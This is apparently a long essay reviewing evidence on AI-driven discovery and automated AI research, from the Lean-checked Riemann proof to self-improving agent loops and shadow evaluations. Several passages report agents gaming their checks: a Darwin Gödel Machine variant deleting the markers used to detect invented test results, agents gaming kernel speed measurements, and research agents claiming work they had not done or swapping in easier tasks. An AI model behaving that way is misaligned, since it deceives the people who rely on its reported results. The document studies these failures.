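Experts can so far give only a first impression of how new the methods are. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected their reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the mathematician Terence Tao also saw large parts of existing theory in it. Others were already discussing what its new ideas might lead to. These reactions suggest that the proof combines mostly known parts in a new way, as general relativity did. Nobody had found this combination in 167 years, so it counts as an idea that people had not had.

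Expert steering mattered much less in other cases. Also on 6 October, OpenAI released a large batch of solutions to open problems, most of them from a single prompt. Torres reports 377 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. By mid-November, many of these had not yet undergone all the Lean checks. One group also found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow did not match the written argument. When the two differ, the Lean proof can be right even though the written explanation is wrong.

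Google DeepMind's result of 2 December involved more human guidance. A team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in the 1980s, and a computer checked the main theorems (Radar Digital, 2026). The conjecture concerns number systems larger than the whole numbers, in which factorisation can stop being unique. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group occurs. For one family of number systems, they predicted that the size of the group is a multiple of 3 about 44% of the time.

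### Has the overall rate of discovery gone up?

Famous results are a poor guide to how much AI has discovered, because companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looked instead for a change in the overall rate of discoveries, made with or without AI. The clearest change was in the rate of finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

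| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, to date shown | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

Experts had inspected some of this code for decades, so people had missed many of these flaws. Not all of the flaws were important. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws marked as AI finds were of low severity. One database recorded 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. However, such attacks often come long after a flaw is disclosed.

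METR found that AI had probably sped up research in mathematics, though the speedup is hard to measure. It checked five published lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 proposal that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis, which was resolved three months after METR's note, is on three of the five lists.

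The number of new papers is a worse measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that papers contain more results than before, whether measured by figures, tables or theorems. It also found that titles and abstracts in AI research have become more alike since late 2022. This somewhat supports Salvaggio's worry about many copies of the same model, though a shared interest in language models would also make titles and abstracts more alike.

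METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to improve a score on a fixed task. Stockfish, a chess program, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. The record for the computation theoretically needed to multiply large tables of numbers has fallen by only 0.1% since 2010, and humans proved every improvement.

If AI were only a fast tester, it should do best at optimisation, which has automatic scores and needs few deep ideas, and worst at hard mathematics. The public data look more like the reverse. METR also found this pattern puzzling, because systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have produced real improvements in individual cases. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, that some tasks may suit language models better than others, that companies may keep their best optimisations secret, or that some of the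 data may be poor. With so many possible explanations, the pattern is only weak evidence about creativity.

### Training a model on the past

Language models are trained on so much text that a sceptic can always suspect an apparent discovery was already in it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed ruling this out by training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

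The main difficulty is having too little text. A group at the University of Zurich trained its Ranke-4B models, which have cut-off dates from 1913 onwards, on about 80 billion tokens (pieces of words) of historical text. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as many. The Zurich group built its models for studying the past, and such small models would be unlikely to find a new theory of gravity whatever their training data. Their failure to find one would therefore be weak evidence about machines in general.

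A success could also be misleading, because old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions that can give away the answer. The experimenter can also give it away by asking about gravity and falling bodies, since Einstein posed that problem himself.

Open problems provide a similar test, with the cut-off set at the present. No model could have read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there wasn't one, and a correct proof of such a famous problem would have been noticed. For obscure questions, it is reasonable to suspect that a model had read the answer, as the eight Erdős problems with forgotten solutions show. This test cannot show whether a machine would have thought of the question.

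### How much of the objection survives?

The main cases compare as follows:

| Result | Who chose the problem | Source of the key idea | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 (2016) | People | AlphaGo | The rules of Go |
| New Erdős solutions | Erdős | Gemini | Mathematicians |
| Estimating quantum states | Aaronson | Mainly ChatGPT | The human authors |
| August zeta result | Sumner, in part | Claude | Mathematicians and Lean |
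| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant | AI models | Lean |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra | Cohen and Lenstra | AI agents and Pagano | Computer check of the main theorems |

People posed almost all of these problems, but posing a problem is different from having the idea that solves it. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he did more than test Fermat's idea. Most human mathematicians also spend their careers on questions that somebody else asked.

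Another reply is that mathematics is unusually easy for machines to search, because a proof checker gives a definite answer. Clark had suggested that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions. Lean can check each intermediate step as well as the final theorem, which makes the search a little like opening Simon's safe with the clicking dials. But Lean confirms only that a step is valid, not that it leads towards the Riemann hypothesis. There are endless valid but useless steps, so nobody could reach a proof of 17 million lines by trying steps at random. For long stretches, Claude chose which steps were worth proving.

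Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules out the possibility that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had for decades named that problem as the one to watch. He expects the same methods to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

That last step is less certain. A training method that helps a small model may not help a large one, whereas a theorem stays true once it is proved. A model can also raise a benchmark score without becoming more capable, but a sound proof checker rejects any attempted proof of a false theorem.

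The general claim that AI can only test human ideas faster is therefore false. These results don't rule out a narrower claim, that AI has shown originality mainly where people had already chosen the question and had a reliable way to check the answer. The August zeta result is only a partial exception, because Claude found the unrequested theorem while working on a question a person had posed. Trials of open-ended research provide better evidence on the narrower claim, because such research has no fixed score to improve and the researcher must decide what would count as an answer.

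## Has AI improved the methods used to build AI?

Parts of AI research have a definite check, as mathematics does. A program can measure how long it takes to train a small model to a given level, so an agent can look for faster methods without a person judging every attempt. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a very simple version of such a search. It repeats four steps:

1. An agent proposes a change to the code that trains a small model.
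2. The changed code trains a model for about five minutes on one chip.
3. The program scores the model by its error at predicting text it has not seen.
4. If the score is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried some 700 changes over about two days and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them when he worked on the same code by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Most were adjustments to constants. A few only changed the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights, so any gain from them was due to chance.

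Nearly every case of a machine improving AI methods uses some version of this loop. The cases differ in what the machine is allowed to change and how much people decide beforehand.

### Searches before agents

Clark traces the idea to architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. They tested 12,800 designs on a standard set of small photographs, using up to 800 graphics chips, and the best one was about as accurate as the best human designs. In 2019 other researchers found that picking designs at random from similar sets of options often did about as well, which meant that much of the skill had gone into defining the options.

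In 2023 another Google team gave its search more freedom by letting a program mutate short pieces of code that adjust a network's weights during training. The researchers then did some tidying of the resulting code to produce Lion, a rule that moves every weight by the same amount and uses less memory than the usual method.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an automated search to find a better rule for reinforcement learning. The rule determines how a program's weights change as it learns, and people normally design it, but Oh's team made it a neural network. Many programs learned to play games with the current rule, then an outer procedure calculated which small changes to the rule would have raised their scores and applied them. The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games, and it also did well on games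 not used in the search. But people had designed the outer procedure, which did not improve during the search.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve shows a Gemini model some earlier versions with their scores and asks for an edit. It then runs the edited program and stores it with its score. It keeps a varied collection of programs because a mediocre one may contain a useful part.

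AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster (a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip). It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Both gains were on code that skilled engineers had already worked on. However, Google reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. This implies that the kernel took up about 5% of that time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

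### Agents that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine had to prove that a change was an improvement before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by a team that included Jeff Clune, tests the change instead. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive and has that agent study its own failures and rewrite its scaffold (the software around the language model). It then tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive, including weak ones that might lead to better agents later.

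After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. It had gained better tools for editing files, and it now tried several solutions and chose among them. In a side experiment, the team asked the system to stop agents from inventing results for tests they had not run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the team used to detect invented results, much as EURISKO's rule had gained credit for other rules' discoveries.

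Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a related system called AIDE², which they built at the startup Weco. In its inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task, such as training a model, guided by a score it can see. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which a verifier scores on hidden data. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The rewritten version then does all the tasks on the same budget, so it can't score higher just by using more resources. AIDE² keeps the new version only if its average score on the hidden data is the best so far.

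In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the average score, from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs produced only two and four successful rewrites, so the main run may have been unusually successful.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included its whole history in each request to the language model. The final agent spreads its effort over five styles of solution and sends short summaries instead, which makes typical requests 7 to 50 times shorter. Some of its additions are useless. For example, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck never changed its choice in the later test runs.

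The improvements carried over to four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all four. On a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, the agent gamed the speed measurement in 32% of cases, down from 55%, although nothing in the loop had rewarded honesty.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic gave agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, which are often wrong, without passing on the mistakes. Researchers use this setup to imitate people supervising models more capable than themselves, which may one day be necessary.

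*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) measures a method's success as the share it recovers of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time with correct labels, the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that reaches 75% using the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those points, for a score of 0.75.

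Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones over 800 hours of combined work. Even so, several of the agents' methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method picked training examples by how well their labels matched which examples the strong model treated as similar, an idea the researchers called alien.

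People had given each agent a different starting direction. When they left these out, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and did worse. Salvaggio's worry about many copies of one model was justified here, though giving the agents different starting directions largely fixed the problem.

The methods worked less well outside the original task. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also say that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

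### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, allows a more direct comparison between AI and people. METR sorted the 77 records and found that four credited an AI system alongside a human contributor. One system replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which cut training time by about 1.2%. Another found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

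METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate and classed them as imports or adaptations of existing ideas. But many recent human records were similar, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody knows how much the human partners steered the agents or how many attempts failed.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had Claude and OpenAI's Codex work on a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights) and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company's paper, reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and that Claude set a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

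The agents depended heavily on other people's published entries. Claude found a key ingredient only because the staff had to restart it and it happened to read the latest public code when it resumed. In one phase, the staff told the agents to try only new ideas, and neither improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later experiment in which the agents had no internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps when the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning ingredient resembled something in the literature, which the models could have remembered from training.

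Almost all the models found the same good ideas. The better models tested them more carefully, retrying rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed and removing parts that no longer helped. This only partly fits the objection. The ideas were old, but agents had to rediscover them and work out how to combine them, and premise 2 (that AI speeds up the running of experiments people design) doesn't cover that work.

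### OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6 Sol

These results all involved small models or scaffolds, but OpenAI has made a claim about a commercial model. In July 2026, the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers multiple weeks. Post-training is the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which reports a model's tests and risks, does not mention Sol's contribution. The claim is therefore hard to interpret, because Sol might have chosen the training methods or might have launched and monitored runs that people had designed, and either could save weeks.

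The closest public measurement is PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train small open models. Clark reported that the best agents in April 2026 scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers released. Sol is newer, so it may well do better, but the benchmark gives some idea of how far ahead human teams were a few months before OpenAI's claim.

### What people decided in advance

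In each documented case, people made four decisions before the loop began:

| System | Goal | Verifier | Budget | Starting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered learning rule | Higher game scores | The games | A set amount of play | A form of rule that people designed |
| AlphaEvolve | Chosen for each problem | An engineer's scoring program | Chosen for each problem | A working program with marked parts |
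| Darwin Gödel Machine | More programming tasks solved | Programming benchmarks | 80 rounds | A simple coding agent |
| AIDE² | Better results on three kinds of task | Scores on hidden data | A fixed sum per task | A cut-down version of an older agent |
| Weak-to-strong researcher | More of the gap recovered | A remote scoring service | Nine agents for about five days | Standard tools and published methods |
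| NanoGPT, offline runs | Fewer training steps | Eight training runs with preset seeds | Eight chips per run, for up to nine days | A well-tuned training program |

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² could rewrite the software around a language model, but neither could retrain the model. The models that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout.

People made these decisions once, and the machines then came up with hundreds or thousands of changes that nobody had suggested. The decisions took skill, and a defender of the objection can fairly argue that they were the hard part. Wen and colleagues removed patterns from their data that would have given away the answers, and their agents still found shortcuts. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in their field is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. How agents perform without a fixed score is a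 separate question.

### Were the improved systems better at improving?

An AI system that finds a better training method has improved AI, but recursion also requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. Researchers can test this by giving the old and new systems the same starting code and budget and seeing which makes more progress.

Most of these projects could not have passed such a test, because the AI improved something other than itself. The NanoGPT agents had accumulated notes after nine days, but were otherwise no better at research than on the first day. AlphaEvolve comes closer, since a faster kernel helps Google train the Gemini models that later versions of AlphaEvolve will use. But the kernel cuts training time by only 1%, and that saving takes months to have any effect on AlphaEvolve.

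Some researchers acknowledge that they use "recursive" loosely. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *ReSI*, a system that repeatedly retrains a model to resist misuse, as recursive in a "bounded, operational sense". The model changes each round, but the search procedure and the evaluation stay the same.

AIDE² is a less obvious case. Although its title refers to recursive self-improvement, Weco's commercial agent did all the editing in every round. Each successful rewrite became the next agent to be edited, but the improved agents never did any of the editing.

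Srikanth and colleagues recognised this and ran a separate comparison, which they call the ignition test. They put the best agent discovered in the first 50 rounds in charge of the outer loop. In a parallel set of runs, Weco's commercial agent did the same job, starting with the same code. After three runs of 50 rounds each, the average scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the individual runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

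Both averages are also close to the original run's 0.778. Perhaps a better scaffold can't raise scores much further on these tasks with the same language model. If so, the test would be poor at distinguishing a good improver from a mediocre one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best positive evidence. In a comparison version, the original agent made all the edits, even as the agents in the archive improved. That version stopped improving sooner and finished with a lower score. The improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents, as one might expect, since the job is mostly programming and they had become better programmers. But a full run took about two weeks, so the comparison is slow to repeat, and improvement within a single run is weak evidence about whether the gains would continue.

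Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improvement loops usually make progress for a while and then level off. Where they level off depends on how good the system is and how well the score measures improvement. An agent that passes every test in a suite gets no further guidance from it. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to update the evaluator along with the agent. This could raise the level at which progress stops, but if the new evaluator is worse than the old one, the agent will improve at the wrong thing.

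### Why running an agent twice does not give twice the progress

If an agent can find a useful improvement for $1,000, a company still can't get a thousand of them by spending $1 million. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks cheaply and quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

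Let λ be the share of possible improvements that agents can reach. If a company spends *A* on agents and *H* on people, the share still to be found is λ*e*^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*hH*), where *a* and *h* are the rates at which agents and people find improvements per unit of spending. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it cannot reduce the second, which is the share that agents can't reach and people haven't yet found.

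Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements, and each round of spending on it finds 80% of the reachable ones that are left. The same money spent on people finds 15% of everything that is left. Starting from the same untouched program, each would have found the following share:

| Rounds of spending | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | 38% | 28% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 39% |
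| 4 | 39.9% | 48% |

The agent looks twice as good as the people after one round, but by the fourth it has almost stopped improving. The company gets the best results by using the agent first and then switching to people.

METR found something like this pattern in July 2026, when it set six agents to work on the 78th version of the NanoGPT program. Human work on that program costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but even the best agent was more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000 of spending, or a speedup of little more than 1%. METR thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a better one would have raised the final speed much.

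Fable 5's 82% looks far better, probably partly because of the starting point. Prime Intellect's agents began with a program known to have a lot of room for improvement, whereas people had been looking for ways to improve METR's for almost two years. Fable 5 is also a stronger model.

The apple-picking model assumes that agents have a limited reach and derives the consequences. It defines a low apple as any improvement the agent can find, whether or not the idea is shallow. Iyer therefore reads too much into the model in *Does AI speed up research* by taking it to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model also does not specify how high the limit is. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they describe the evidence as a loose reading.

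The limit also rises with each generation of AI, because a more capable generation can find improvements in code that its predecessor could not improve further. In Cunningham and Shetty's account, self-improvement becomes recursive when these improvements make the next generation more capable. The process sustains itself only if each gain in capability leads to enough new improvements to produce at least an equal gain in the following generation. Cunningham and Shetty also express this condition in terms of the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Each doubling of that length has to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

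Whether AI improves the methods used to build it depends on how many improvements are slightly too hard for current agents to find, and nobody has counted them. Cunningham and Shetty expect many in prompts and scaffolds, which are cheap to test, and fewer in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at full scale can require a very expensive run.

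## Can AI choose and design its own research?

An agent that tunes training code soon finds out whether a change helped. Open-ended research doesn't provide such quick feedback, so a researcher who wants to know why a retrained model behaves oddly has to decide what to measure and when to abandon an approach. The objection is that only people can make these decisions.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

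In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford compared research ideas from people and from a language model. Forty-nine researchers wrote proposals on topics in language processing, and the model wrote proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals without knowing which were the model's, and rated its ideas as more novel, with an average of 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ideas. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model produced on a topic were distinct.

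The next year the team assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to explain why judging research by how it reads is risky.

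A proposal can look novel because everyone who thought of it before saw why it would fail. People carried out both sets of ideas, so the comparison concerns only the quality of the ideas. It gives some support to the objection as applied to the models of 2024.

### AI-written papers in peer review

Other groups have had AI do the whole project and submitted the resulting papers to conferences. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Later that year, the main conference in computational linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the startup Intology, although people prepared the manuscript and answered the reviewers.

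It is hard to know how many attempts failed for each such success, because few papers report their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six agents write a machine-learning paper without help. Three broke down during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

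Reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees judge some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers, since they cost little to generate. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

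*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that one automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own.

### Shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a different kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review its work. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

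It used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first is about whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, can be split into separate traits that engineers control by changing the model's weights. The second is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they learned from. The agent had to design an alarm that detects drops in accuracy without access to the right answers and ignores harmless changes in the data.

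The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each one, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days with $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics chips and full access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The authors then filled in a standard conference review:

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
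| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to the ones their own teams had started with. The agents also did almost all of the engineering alone. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

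Both agents narrowed their research too early when their first experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods, but after only five hours it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The alarm agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests on mostly artificial data. It then argued that no signal from inside such a model could do better than simpler methods, and spent the remaining days writing up that argument. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its results were correct, but they couldn't support a claim about every possible signal.

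From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They relied on small or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They responded uncreatively to problems with the research design. Their own AI reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a more lenient tool that recommended accepting early drafts.
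3. They did not backtrack from dead ends. They reran individual experiments but never started the project again, although they could have handed it to a fresh copy of the model at any time.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their credits, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection.
5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool it had.

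Yang worried that self-improvement would stop if an AI could not tell whether its work was good. In these runs, the agents got fairly accurate verdicts from their own AI reviewer but made little use of them. The AI reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers found, but listed the fatal ones among dozens of trivial ones. The accuracy of these verdicts doesn't prove that AI can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been just as accurate.

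The team repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, in case OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. Sol did better in finding a dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, but it made no new contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. No human outsider took the same test, so it is unclear how well a good researcher would have done in six days on a question that took the authors months. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclosed this, published the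 reviews and logs, and reported that their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were stuck on their first idea.

Companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, was not an option because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Fifteen open problems from scientists

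*Into the Unknown* covers more problems and newer models. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, an agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's suggested direction, and a full list of the conditions a good follow-up must meet.

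Some of the problems only require the agent to beat an existing method, but about half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to decide which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes wrong.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds of revising their own work. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times against two checklists. The first covered integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. The second covered what the scientist asked for, including the files to hand in and the conditions for success. A paper counted as valid only if it passed every item on both checklists, and none did.

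| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Average share of the scientist's items passed | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% | 0 |
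| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 44% | 0 |

The headline result of zero is partly due to strict grading. If a checklist had 20 items and an agent passed each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 20 only 3% of the time. Missing paperwork, such as a dated plan or a complete training log, counted against 128 of the papers, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The benchmark also has no human baseline, and a busy scientist might leave out a dated plan too. The last column of the table is probably a fairer measure, and by that measure 12 of the 135 papers came close to what the scientist wanted.

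GPT-6 Astra was also grading its own papers when it came top, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Some of this looks more like carelessness than deceit. Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of formulas at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept trusting it even though four planned experiments were missing.

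Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent checked its own work leniently in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and documented this instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something easier. More time doesn't seem to help, since an agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

People supplied the research idea in every one of these problems. Those who raise the objection accept that AI can test human ideas quickly, but most of these agents could not be relied on to do even that without supervision, at least when they had to work out the experiments themselves.

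### Getting agents to start over

The failure to backtrack may be partly due to how the scaffold handles an agent's memory. A language model reads its own earlier work before each step, so a long record of one approach tends to make it continue with that approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that more computing power did not close the gap. Each run had settled in what he calls an "idea basin", a small region of the possible solutions.

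His remedy is to periodically split the agent into several copies. Each copy keeps the files but starts a new conversation, so it isn't reading pages of its earlier reasoning. After a fixed period, the scaffold continues with the highest-scoring copy. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several independent runs, with the same total computing power.

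So at least some of the problem can be fixed without a better model. But the method needs a score to pick the best copy, and neither shadow evaluation had one. An AI reviewer's ratings could replace the score if they were good enough, but Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that they were.

### Epoch AI's tests

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a test that falls between a fixed-score task and open-ended research. Agents had to invent a new training method, which Epoch scored on a fixed measure and compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

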